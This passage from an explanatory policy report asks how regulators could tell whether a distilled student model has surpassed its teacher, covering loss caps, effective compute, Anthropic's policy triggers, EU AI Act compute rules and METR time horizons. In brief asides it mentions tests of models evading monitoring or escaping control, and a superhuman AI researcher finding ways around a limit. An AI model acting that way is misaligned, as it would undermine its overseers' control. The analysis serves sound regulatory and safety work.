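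Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track measures such as a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories would test unreleased models. Developers would wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

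### How much progress a limit would miss

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve at constant loss, but not how fast they usually do. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this in November 2026 from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted the equation

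index = a + b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date).

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in the Epoch index among models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain. Under a cap, developers would move money and staff from pretraining to other work, which might then speed up. The sample is also small. Changes such as using models from a single developer shifted the estimate noticeably, though 52% stayed within the error range each time.

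c is also hard to use in a rule about teachers because it measures everything that improved outside pretraining. That probably includes distillation, since developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger ones, and the equation cannot separate distillation from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. At 6.9 points a year, successive students whose base models had the same loss would gain enough to cover a margin of 2 index points in about three and a half months.

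### Models that split text differently

Kaplan notes that each laboratory used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The Claude values near 0.28 and the OpenAI values near 0.9 therefore don't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well.

Loss per token is hard to compare across models partly because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 240. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 400, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.60. A rule that flags models with a loss below 0.7 per token would flag only the second, although both predict the passage equally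 well.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.24. Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI-linked commenters quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard, and Ivanov's estimate already includes one. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The objection about tokens seems much less serious than Kaplan's, though the adjustment has to happen before anyone sets a limit. OpenAI's own curve may mix two ways of splitting text, because the company changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as thezvi notes.

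The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI used held-out code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more on code, which could exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the main result barely changed between them, though individual datasets agreed less closely. But those were general-purpose models. A student trained narrowly could easily do well on one kind of text and badly on another.

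### Why some critics would still accept a limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could game the measure. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about subtler cases, such as a developer that trains its model to predict several tokens at once or uses training data that happens to make ordinary prediction worse. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model themselves to bring out any ability the developer has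 hidden.

They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. A laboratory that had reached the limit could keep discovering better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit was lifted, or they could be stolen. Further training of existing base models might also be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang is a net harm only if the later catch-up outweighs the time gained, and developers could tighten the first standard after seeing how people gamed it. They would support the proposal much more strongly if the limit also covered research into better pretraining methods. MIRI's draft treaty includes research restrictions with a similar aim.

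### Applying loss to a student and its teacher

Pachocki, Kaplan, and Larsen and colleagues all discuss how to pace whole laboratories. None proposes loss as a test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher, so using it that way is an inference from their arguments.

One possible rule is that a student has surpassed its teacher when its base model has a lower loss per character on the same text. This rule misses the effects of distillation after pretraining, which most of the experiments described so far used. Fine-tuning creates a new version of the student but doesn't change the saved base model or its loss. The invented student's mathematics score rose from 50 to 82 during training, but the verdict under this rule would be the same before and after.

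Under the rule, a student can also count as having surpassed its teacher before the teacher has supplied anything. Suppose a developer used o3 to teach GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, so it would break the rule on the first day, even though its index is 12 points below o3's. If GPT-4.5 taught o3 instead, o3 would count as the weaker model no matter how much it gained.

Measuring the finished student instead of its base model would not solve this. Later training rewards a model for writing good answers, which is a different task from predicting what other people wrote. The student's loss on ordinary text may therefore rise even as it becomes more capable.

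Distillation during pretraining is different because it can raise or lower the base model's loss. A student that learns from the teacher's full probabilities gets more information from each token, and may predict ordinary text better than it would have otherwise. A student trained on a narrow set of the teacher's worked solutions may solve more problems but predict ordinary text worse. For example, loss on an encyclopedia would probably have understated phi-4's ability in mathematics.

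Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text and 1.0 on mathematics, and the student has 2.2 and 0.7.

| Test text | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 80% ordinary, 20% mathematics | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Half and half | 1.50 | 1.45 |

The teacher has the lower loss on the first mixture, and the student has the lower loss on the second. Loss is also an average, and whoever selects the text decides how much each kind of text counts.

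The teacher must not write the test text, just as it must not supply the answer key. If the text consists of samples from the teacher, with p as the teacher's probabilities and q as the student's, the student's expected loss at each step is

−Σ p(w) · ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) · ln p(w) + D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence given earlier, which is never negative. The first term on the right is the teacher's own expected loss, so no student can beat its teacher at predicting the teacher's text. Since the web now contains a great deal of model-written text, testers should use new human writing and keep it private.

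Loss is still of some use in this kind of rule when a developer pretrains a student from scratch on material from a teacher. Testers can measure it at every checkpoint with little compute, and a long enough text involves so many predictions that luck matters much less than on a 200-question test. If the student's loss falls below that of the teacher's base model, the regulator has a reason to order full ability tests before the developer trains the student further. A loss above the teacher's should not excuse the student from those tests, since developers can easily raise it.

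A regulator that wrote loss into the rule would need a margin, which would be hard to choose given OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the trend across OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.022 would allow a student a year's progress beyond its teacher at the old rate, but only about seven weeks' progress at the new one.

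## Converting the difference into training compute

A 12-point lead in mathematics and a 4-point lead in biology are hard to compare, because a point may be much easier to gain on one test than on the other. The idea behind effective compute is to express each gap as the extra training compute that would normally close it, which makes the gaps roughly comparable. Testers can do this because models built by the same method usually score higher when they get more training compute.

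Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, defines effective compute as a ratio. A model has K times the effective compute of a baseline if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have done with K times the training compute. The source of the improvement doesn't matter, so a K of 4 could come from four times as many chips, a better training method, or a good teacher.

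### Reading a model off the curve

Testers choose a reference family, which is a series of models of different sizes trained with the same method and data mix. They test every model and fit a curve of performance against training compute. Then they find the training compute at which the curve reaches the student's performance, do the same for the teacher, and divide the student's figure by the teacher's. The teacher doesn't have to belong to the family, and the calculation doesn't use the amount of compute the teacher's developer actually used.

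If the measure of performance is pretraining loss, the usual curve is

L = E + A · C^(−a).

C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets how far above E the curve starts, and a sets how quickly it falls. Solving for C gives

C = ( A / (L − E) )^(1/a),

and A cancels when the testers divide the student's compute by the teacher's:

C_student / C_teacher = ( (L_teacher − E) / (L_student − E) )^(1/a).

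If a model family has E = 1.5 and a = 0.15, and the teacher has a loss of 2.00 and the student a loss of 1.95, the compute ratio is (0.50 / 0.45)^6.67, or about 2. The 2.5% reduction in loss therefore corresponds to about twice the training compute.

The result is much less reliable for a student far ahead of the models in the family. A second curve, with E = 1.7 and a = 0.25, has the same slope at a loss of 2.00 and might fit the family's results about as well. For each curve, the table shows the student's effective compute as a multiple of the teacher's.

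| Student's loss | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.85 | 11 | 16 |
| 1.75 | 102 | 1,296 |

The second curve gives no compute figure for a loss of 1.70 or below, because no amount of compute would get the reference family's loss that low.

Since loss misses most of what a model gains after pretraining, a capability index suits a finished student better. If the reference family gains q index points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

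C_student / C_teacher = 10^( (I_student − I_teacher) / q ).

The invented student was about 1 index point behind its teacher when all six tests had the same slope. With a q of 10, that gap puts it at about 0.8 times the teacher's effective compute. For this version, the models in the family also need standard later training. Otherwise the student would get credit for the benefits of ordinary fine-tuning, which any model could have had.

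### The invented student, test by test

The same formula works for a single benchmark, with the scores in place of the index values and the family's gain on that benchmark in place of q. The gains below are invented, like the scores.

| Test | Student's lead | Family's gain per tenfold compute | Student's effective compute (teacher = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +12 | 10 | 16 |
| Coding | +4 | 8 | 3.2 |
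| Factual knowledge | −18 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Long tasks | −12 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Biology troubleshooting | +4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Cyber tasks | −4 | 8 | 0.3 |

In mathematics, the student performs like a reference model trained with 16 times the teacher's compute, but in factual knowledge it performs like one trained with a hundredth of the teacher's compute. The highest multiple is about 1,600 times the lowest, so this student's performance can't be converted into a single effective compute figure.

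Testers could still average the six multiples by taking their geometric mean, which puts the student at about 0.6 times the teacher's effective compute, so the teacher is ahead. The geometric mean favors the same model whether the testers divide student by teacher or teacher by student, but the ordinary average does not. It puts the student at 3.8 times the teacher's effective compute with the first method and the teacher at 19 times the student's with the second.

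That verdict depends on the reference family. To get the logarithm of the geometric mean, we divide the student's lead on each test by the family's gain on that test and average the results, so tests on which the family improves slowly get more weight. Suppose another family gains 18 points in factual knowledge and 24 in long tasks for every tenfold increase in compute, perhaps because its developer used different data, and matches the first family on everything else. Measured against this family, the student's deficits equal half as many factors of ten in compute, so its geometric mean rises to 1.08 and it has surpassed its teacher. Choosing a family is therefore another way of choosing weights, and it is harder for outsiders to notice.

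Slow improvement also magnifies small differences. On a test where the family gains only 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 4-point lead corresponds to 100 times the compute. The conversion magnifies noise in the same way. The 95% interval for the student's biology lead ran from about −3 to +11 points, which converts to between 0.4 and 24 times the teacher's effective compute.

If the teacher is among the largest models, nobody has trained a reference model with 16 times its compute, so the figure of 16 for mathematics comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. The line must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%. Testers should report such a result as "beyond the family's range" instead of giving a number.

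Conversion is still useful when the family covers both models and the tests give fairly similar multiples, because a regulator can learn more from "about twice the compute" than from "3 points ahead". For an uneven student, the separate multiples are more informative than their mean. A regulator who still wants the mean should choose the family, the tests and the averaging method before anyone trains the student.

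### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a new model needed a full safety assessment. Under Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, staff first checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. A model met this standard if it showed a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though a designated company officer could still order it.

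For an uneven model, the outcome could depend on which domains count as risk-relevant. Anthropic planned to track a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its danger thresholds, and gave coding and science as examples. If this check were used to compare the invented student with its teacher, the geometric mean for coding and biology would be 3.2 times the teacher's effective compute, below the trigger. Adding mathematics would raise the mean to 5.4 times, above the trigger. So someone would first have to decide whether mathematics is a risk-relevant domain.

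Staff compared each model with the last model that had received a full assessment, not with its immediate predecessor. Small gains over several models could therefore add up and set off the trigger, as they could with a frozen baseline.

The policy also had a provision that resembles a rule against one model surpassing another. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", which a footnote defined as 1x or more in effective compute. Staff would compare the new model with the existing one during pretraining and pause training if it caught up. This plan was unusual because a comparison between two models could stop a training run. But the comparison would have missed any capabilities the new model gained from a teacher after pretraining.

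In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic calls the measurement of effective compute an open research question and says it may replace the method. The second condition was based on elapsed time because nobody had a good way to measure improvements from fine-tuning and prompting, which most distillation resembles. The first version of the policy had required a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous levels of ability. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

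Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no fourfold trigger. It requires a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever Anthropic publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. "Significantly" has no numerical definition, which leaves room for judgment. That suits a voluntary policy better than a law that a developer might contest.

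A related idea appears in a footnote about the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Progress at twice that pace would give an 81-fold scaleup in a year, not 18-fold, because the gains multiply.

### How fast methods improve

A regulator who sets a margin in effective compute needs to know how much ordinary progress that margin represents. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with data on the training compute of leading models, and estimated that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute each year. For its treaty, MIRI uses a figure of about three times.

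After two years, a developer would need a ninth of the original compute on the lower estimate and a thirty-sixth on the higher. Better methods alone would produce a fourfold gain in about 15 months at the lower rate and about 9 months at the higher. The true rate could lie outside this range, because leading developers increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The rate probably also differs between subjects.

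At these rates, a student that starts training a year after its teacher, with the same amount of compute, could reach three to six times the teacher's effective compute without learning anything from the teacher. So a high ratio cannot show that the teacher was responsible. If the rule specifically covers AI-made training material, the regulator would also need a control, such as a model trained the same way but without the teacher's contribution.

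### The compute that developers actually spend

Effective compute describes how well a model performs. For a distilled student, it can differ greatly from the compute that went into the model.

For example, suppose a student has 30 billion parameters and its teacher has 300 billion, and each was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. The student's developer later fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of the teacher's answers. The teacher writes eight answers of about the same length for every one the developer keeps. Writing text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, because the model doesn't have to learn from the tokens it produces.

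| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student on the answers | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Writing the answers, including the rejected ones | 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^9) | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

Writing the answers took about 27 times as much compute as training the student on them, and training the teacher took 100,000 times as much. The student's training takes little compute because it relies on a teacher that has already been trained.

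There are three reasonable ways to count the training compute. The narrowest includes only the student's own training. It is the easiest to check, since an inspector needs to watch only one developer's chips, but it leaves out the compute used to run the teacher.

A wider count also includes the compute used to generate the training data. This seems fair because the developer used that compute for this student, including to generate the extra answers that filtering rejected. The total is harder to check when the developer buys the answers from another company, because the developer may not know how large the teacher is. If many students learn from the same dataset, adding the full amount to each student's total would count the same compute repeatedly, while adding it only to the first student's total would omit it from the others.

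The widest count includes the teacher's training compute. The argument for this is that the student's new ability came from that training. Otherwise, a company could train a huge model, never release it, and put out a series of students that each appear to have used little compute. But this count adds the same amount to every student of a given teacher, whether the student learned from a billion tokens or a few hundred answers. Even a tiny student that sorts customer complaints would be assigned the teacher's full 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the total among the students doesn't help much, because each student's share would shrink as more students were trained, though none would become less capable.

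No way of counting the compute spent on the student gives its effective compute. Suppose the reference family would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match this teacher, and the student, like the invented one, performs in mathematics like a reference model trained with 16 times that, or about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The four steps in the table add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7% of that figure. The rest would have to come from better methods, such as filtering the answers and concentrating on one subject. A regulator could use the compute spent to decide which students to inspect, but should base the verdict on how the models perform.

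### What the EU counts

The European Union's AI Act already relies on training compute, so its regulators have had to decide how to treat a teacher's compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain which compute counts toward the total.

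| Compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The student's own pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including the discarded samples |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a model whose parameters the student starts from | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score the student's answers | No |
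| Experiments in data generation that fail and leave nothing in use | No |

This is close to the middle count. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. MIRI's draft, by contrast, apparently leaves out text that a teacher writes in advance.

Under these rules, the student in the earlier calculation has a total of about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Including the compute used to train its teacher would raise the total to about 2 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The exemption for teachers therefore determines whether this student is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. The exemption is somewhat at odds with the European Commission's general rule, which counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

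Some of the list's distinctions are also odd. The teacher's training compute counts toward a student's total if the student starts from a copy of the teacher's parameters, but not if it learns the same abilities from the teacher's answers. A developer can exclude the compute used to generate its data by making the data public. The guidelines justify this exemption on practical grounds, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Discarded samples count and failed experiments don't, but whether something is classed as one or the other depends partly on how the developer describes its work.

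Estimates may also be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still have given an acceptable estimate.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which excludes the compute used to write data. This narrower total helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines suggest, as an indication, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to produce language, or to produce images or video from text. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two documents.

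### The one-third threshold for modified models

Many students start as another company's open model, which raises the question of when the result legally becomes a new model. The European Commission says a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

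If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would include minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones.

Distillation falls far short of this threshold. A third of the 30-billion-parameter student's pretraining compute is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 3,000 times what the fine-tuning used. The developer could take the student well past its teacher in mathematics without making a significant change by this indicative measure. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

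Lawyers noticed the weakness almost immediately. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. It gives no measurements, but some of the small students described earlier also improved greatly after fine-tuning. The one-third threshold may work for deciding who must file paperwork, where missing a small modification does little harm, but it would be a poor test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher.

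The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's July 2026 changes to the Act mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses and appear to have left the thresholds unchanged. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary that the law firm Mayer Brown published that month, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

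## Testing for dangerous capabilities

The EU uses training compute as a rough sign that a model could be dangerous. A regulator could instead test for the danger directly and ignore most of the capability profile. The hypothetical student is 18 points behind its teacher in factual knowledge and 12 ahead in mathematics, but neither gap matters much to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

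Dangerous-capability evaluations usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or escape their control. A rule that counted only these capabilities would let developers make cheap student models that beat their teachers at translation. It would also prevent developers from keeping a dangerous student legal by leaving it worse than its teacher at recalling obscure facts.

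A regulator who takes this approach should judge each danger separately, because being bad at hacking doesn't make a model's help with biology any safer. The invented student leads its teacher by 4 points on biology and trails by 4 on cyber tasks. Averaging the scores would produce a tie, but judging them separately would put the student ahead on biology, provided the lead isn't due to chance.

Testers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of. General ability also makes a model more dangerous, since a student that improves at mathematics and long projects may also become better at AI research. Testers can therefore still use general scores to decide which students need the more expensive tests.

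### How the tests work

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the main methods. The quickest is to give the model a set of questions. The Language Agent Biology Benchmark, for example, covers practical research tasks in biology, and other sets test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Testers vary the wording of the questions and check whether the model refused to answer. But a model that knows a subject well may still be unable to carry out a project in it.

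Simulated tasks get closer to that. The model receives a goal and a set of tools inside an isolated computer system, and a program or an expert checks whether it succeeded.

Trials with people take the longest. Testers give beginners a harmless stand-in for part of a dangerous project, let some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without a model and 18 of 100 succeed with the teacher. The teacher's uplift, or the increase in the success rate, is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +18.

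Comparing the teacher with a student in this way is harder still. If the true success rates were 18% with the teacher and 22% with the student, testers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials are therefore much more useful for detecting a large danger than for ranking two similar models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that tie such results to thresholds. Each framework lists abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A project can continue after its model reaches a threshold, but some frameworks then require particular safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

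Developers usually begin with the simplest assessment that could give a clear answer. If a new model consistently scores below one they have already judged safe, they can often stop there. Otherwise, they may look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe most attackers lack, and test whether the model provides it. If they can't identify any remaining bottleneck, they may simulate a large part of the threat from start to finish.

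The opening comparison resembles a test of whether a student has surpassed its teacher, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts it only if either the older model was safe without safeguards or the new model gets similar safeguards. If a teacher is safe only because its developer filters requests and watches for misuse, its safety is not evidence that a student anyone can download is also safe.

Developers like to use benchmarks that correlate with many abilities, so that they don't have to test every dangerous subject exhaustively. This works for a student that is weaker than its teacher at everything, but it can miss a dangerous strength in an uneven one. The invented student averages 52.7 to its teacher's 55, so it might pass despite its higher biology score. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model's general test scores can stay flat while it improves in a narrow, risky field. Distillation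 on one subject can easily produce such a model, so developers should test a distilled student for each dangerous capability, whatever its average.

### Ahead of the teacher or past the danger line

Whether a student is dangerous depends on how its capability compares with a fixed threshold, not with its teacher's capability, so a student can be dangerous without surpassing its teacher or surpass its teacher without being dangerous. For example, if experts set the threshold on some test at 60, a student that scores 65 is over it even if its teacher scores 80.

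| Student's position | Teacher | Student | Rule against surpassing the teacher | Rule against crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the teacher, below the line | 50 | 40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Behind the teacher, past the line | 80 | 70 | Forbidden for neither training nor release | Forbidden |
| Ahead of the teacher, below the line | 30 | 45 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ahead of the teacher, past the line | 55 | 75 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

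The student that scores 70 never exceeds its teacher, so the relative rule would permit any number of such students. Each would be another dangerous model, probably cheaper to run than the teacher and perhaps without its safeguards. The relative rule is defensible if the teacher is already free to download, because a weaker copy then adds little to what an attacker can do. That reasoning does not apply if the teacher is available only through a company that monitors its customers.

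The student that scores 45 has surpassed a harmless teacher. Stopping it would prevent no immediate harm, and the only good reason to stop it is the trend. If the next generation gains another 15 points, it will reach the line. An absolute rule would allow the current student and stop the next one, as long as testers caught it in time. They would be more likely to catch it if they set an alert level at, say, 50 and tested more often above it.

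Both rules forbid the student that scores 75, provided that testers check it before training ends.

For weapons and cyberattack, the absolute rule seems better than the relative one because it is based on how much harm the student could do. But someone has to set the threshold, and no test score gives a precise probability of real harm. The relative rule needs only the student's and teacher's scores. A regulator could use both rules, requiring the full set of tests for any student that surpasses its teacher in a dangerous subject, then using the absolute threshold to make the decision.

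### When harm takes several steps

Serious harm usually requires several steps to succeed. Suppose a project has four required steps, and success at one doesn't change the odds of success at another.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Student | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 15% |

The last column is 0.6^4 for the teacher and 0.9^3 × 0.2 for the student. Testing each step separately would give a confusing picture, because the student is 30 points ahead on three steps and 40 points behind on step 4. Its average is higher, 72.5% to 60%, but if the experts had named step 4 as the bottleneck, testers might clear the student and worry about the teacher. Over the whole project the two are nearly level, and confirming the small difference would take about 7,100 complete attempts by each model.

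But attackers don't have to rely on one model for every step. The next table shows the chance of completing the project when they get some help with step 4.

| How step 4 gets done | Teacher does the rest | Student does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, one try | 13% | 15% |
| The same model, up to five tries | 21% | 49% |
| The other model, one try | 4% | 44% |
| A person or tool that succeeds 90% of the time | 19% | 66% |

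If a competent person does step 4, the student is more than three times as dangerous as the teacher. Extra tries help only if someone can tell that a step has failed and has the resources to repeat it. This is often true of software and less often true of laboratory work.

Someone who has both models can give the first three steps to the student and the last to the teacher, and succeed 44% of the time, about three times as often as with either alone. Any rule that compares the two models can miss this danger, because the student adds it even if testers conclude that it hasn't surpassed its teacher. Testers should therefore report the result for each step, for the whole project, and for the whole project with the model's weakest step done for it.

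The steps of a real project are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the project may fail at all of them, so multiplying its scores on separate steps gives only a rough estimate of its chance of completing the whole project. Some complete simulations are therefore worth the expense.

### AI research

A ban on self-improvement is meant to stop models from building better models, so ability at AI research is the measure closest to its purpose. A student that is better than its teacher at designing and running experiments can speed up work on its successor, even if it is worse at everything else. Being better at translation would do little to speed up that work.

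METR measures part of this ability with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method for its earlier set of tasks, over a hundred of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people do most of the tasks first, and the typical time they take becomes the task's length. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from length. The curve can be written as

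p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, and not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

Which of two uneven models ranks higher on this measure can also depend on the success rate chosen. Suppose the teacher has h = 4 hours and b = 1, and the student has h = 3 hours and b = 2. The teacher has the longer 50% horizon, but the student has the longer 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, at 1.5 hours compared with the teacher's 1 hour.

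Two models with the same horizon may also succeed at different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described those tasks as nearly saturated by February, and METR later warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) introduced a replacement that pairs time horizons with a capability index called the MCI.

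The new set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about eightfold at the four-month doubling time in METR's original chart.

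METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of these evaluations useful. It adds that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, when a year earlier models were clearly below it. So models have also improved quickly at designing evaluations, though not yet enough for METR to use their work.

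Newer models are harder to measure partly because the tasks have become so long. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Judgment tasks have no automatic answer key, so people have to grade them. METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to establish a trend.

In experiments with working programmers, METR found that some declined to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The results therefore probably understated how much AI helped.

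### How far to trust a lead in time horizon

These uncertainties matter less for a comparison between two models than for an absolute threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times can move every horizon by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 40 hours could really be at 17 or 92, so the measurement can't show whether it exceeds a legal limit of 50 hours. But if the error changes the teacher's and student's horizons by the same factor, their ratio stays the same.

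A rule capping a student's time horizon at twice its teacher's would allow larger gains in capability in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

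Work inside companies also looks harder for models than the tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success, estimated from METR's chart, with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that top its capability index.

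A student's lead on well-defined, checkable tasks can be real and still shrink or disappear on research that requires judgment, so a regulator needs tests of both kinds of task.

### Measuring the help a model gives

A regulator can also measure how much each model helps a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

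This design works well for comparing a student with its teacher because it needs no danger threshold, no estimate of how long the task should take, and no control group working without AI. It also allows a person to make up for steps the model does badly, as happens in most research now. The pilot had only one task, though, and an uneven student might do better than its teacher on that task but worse on another.

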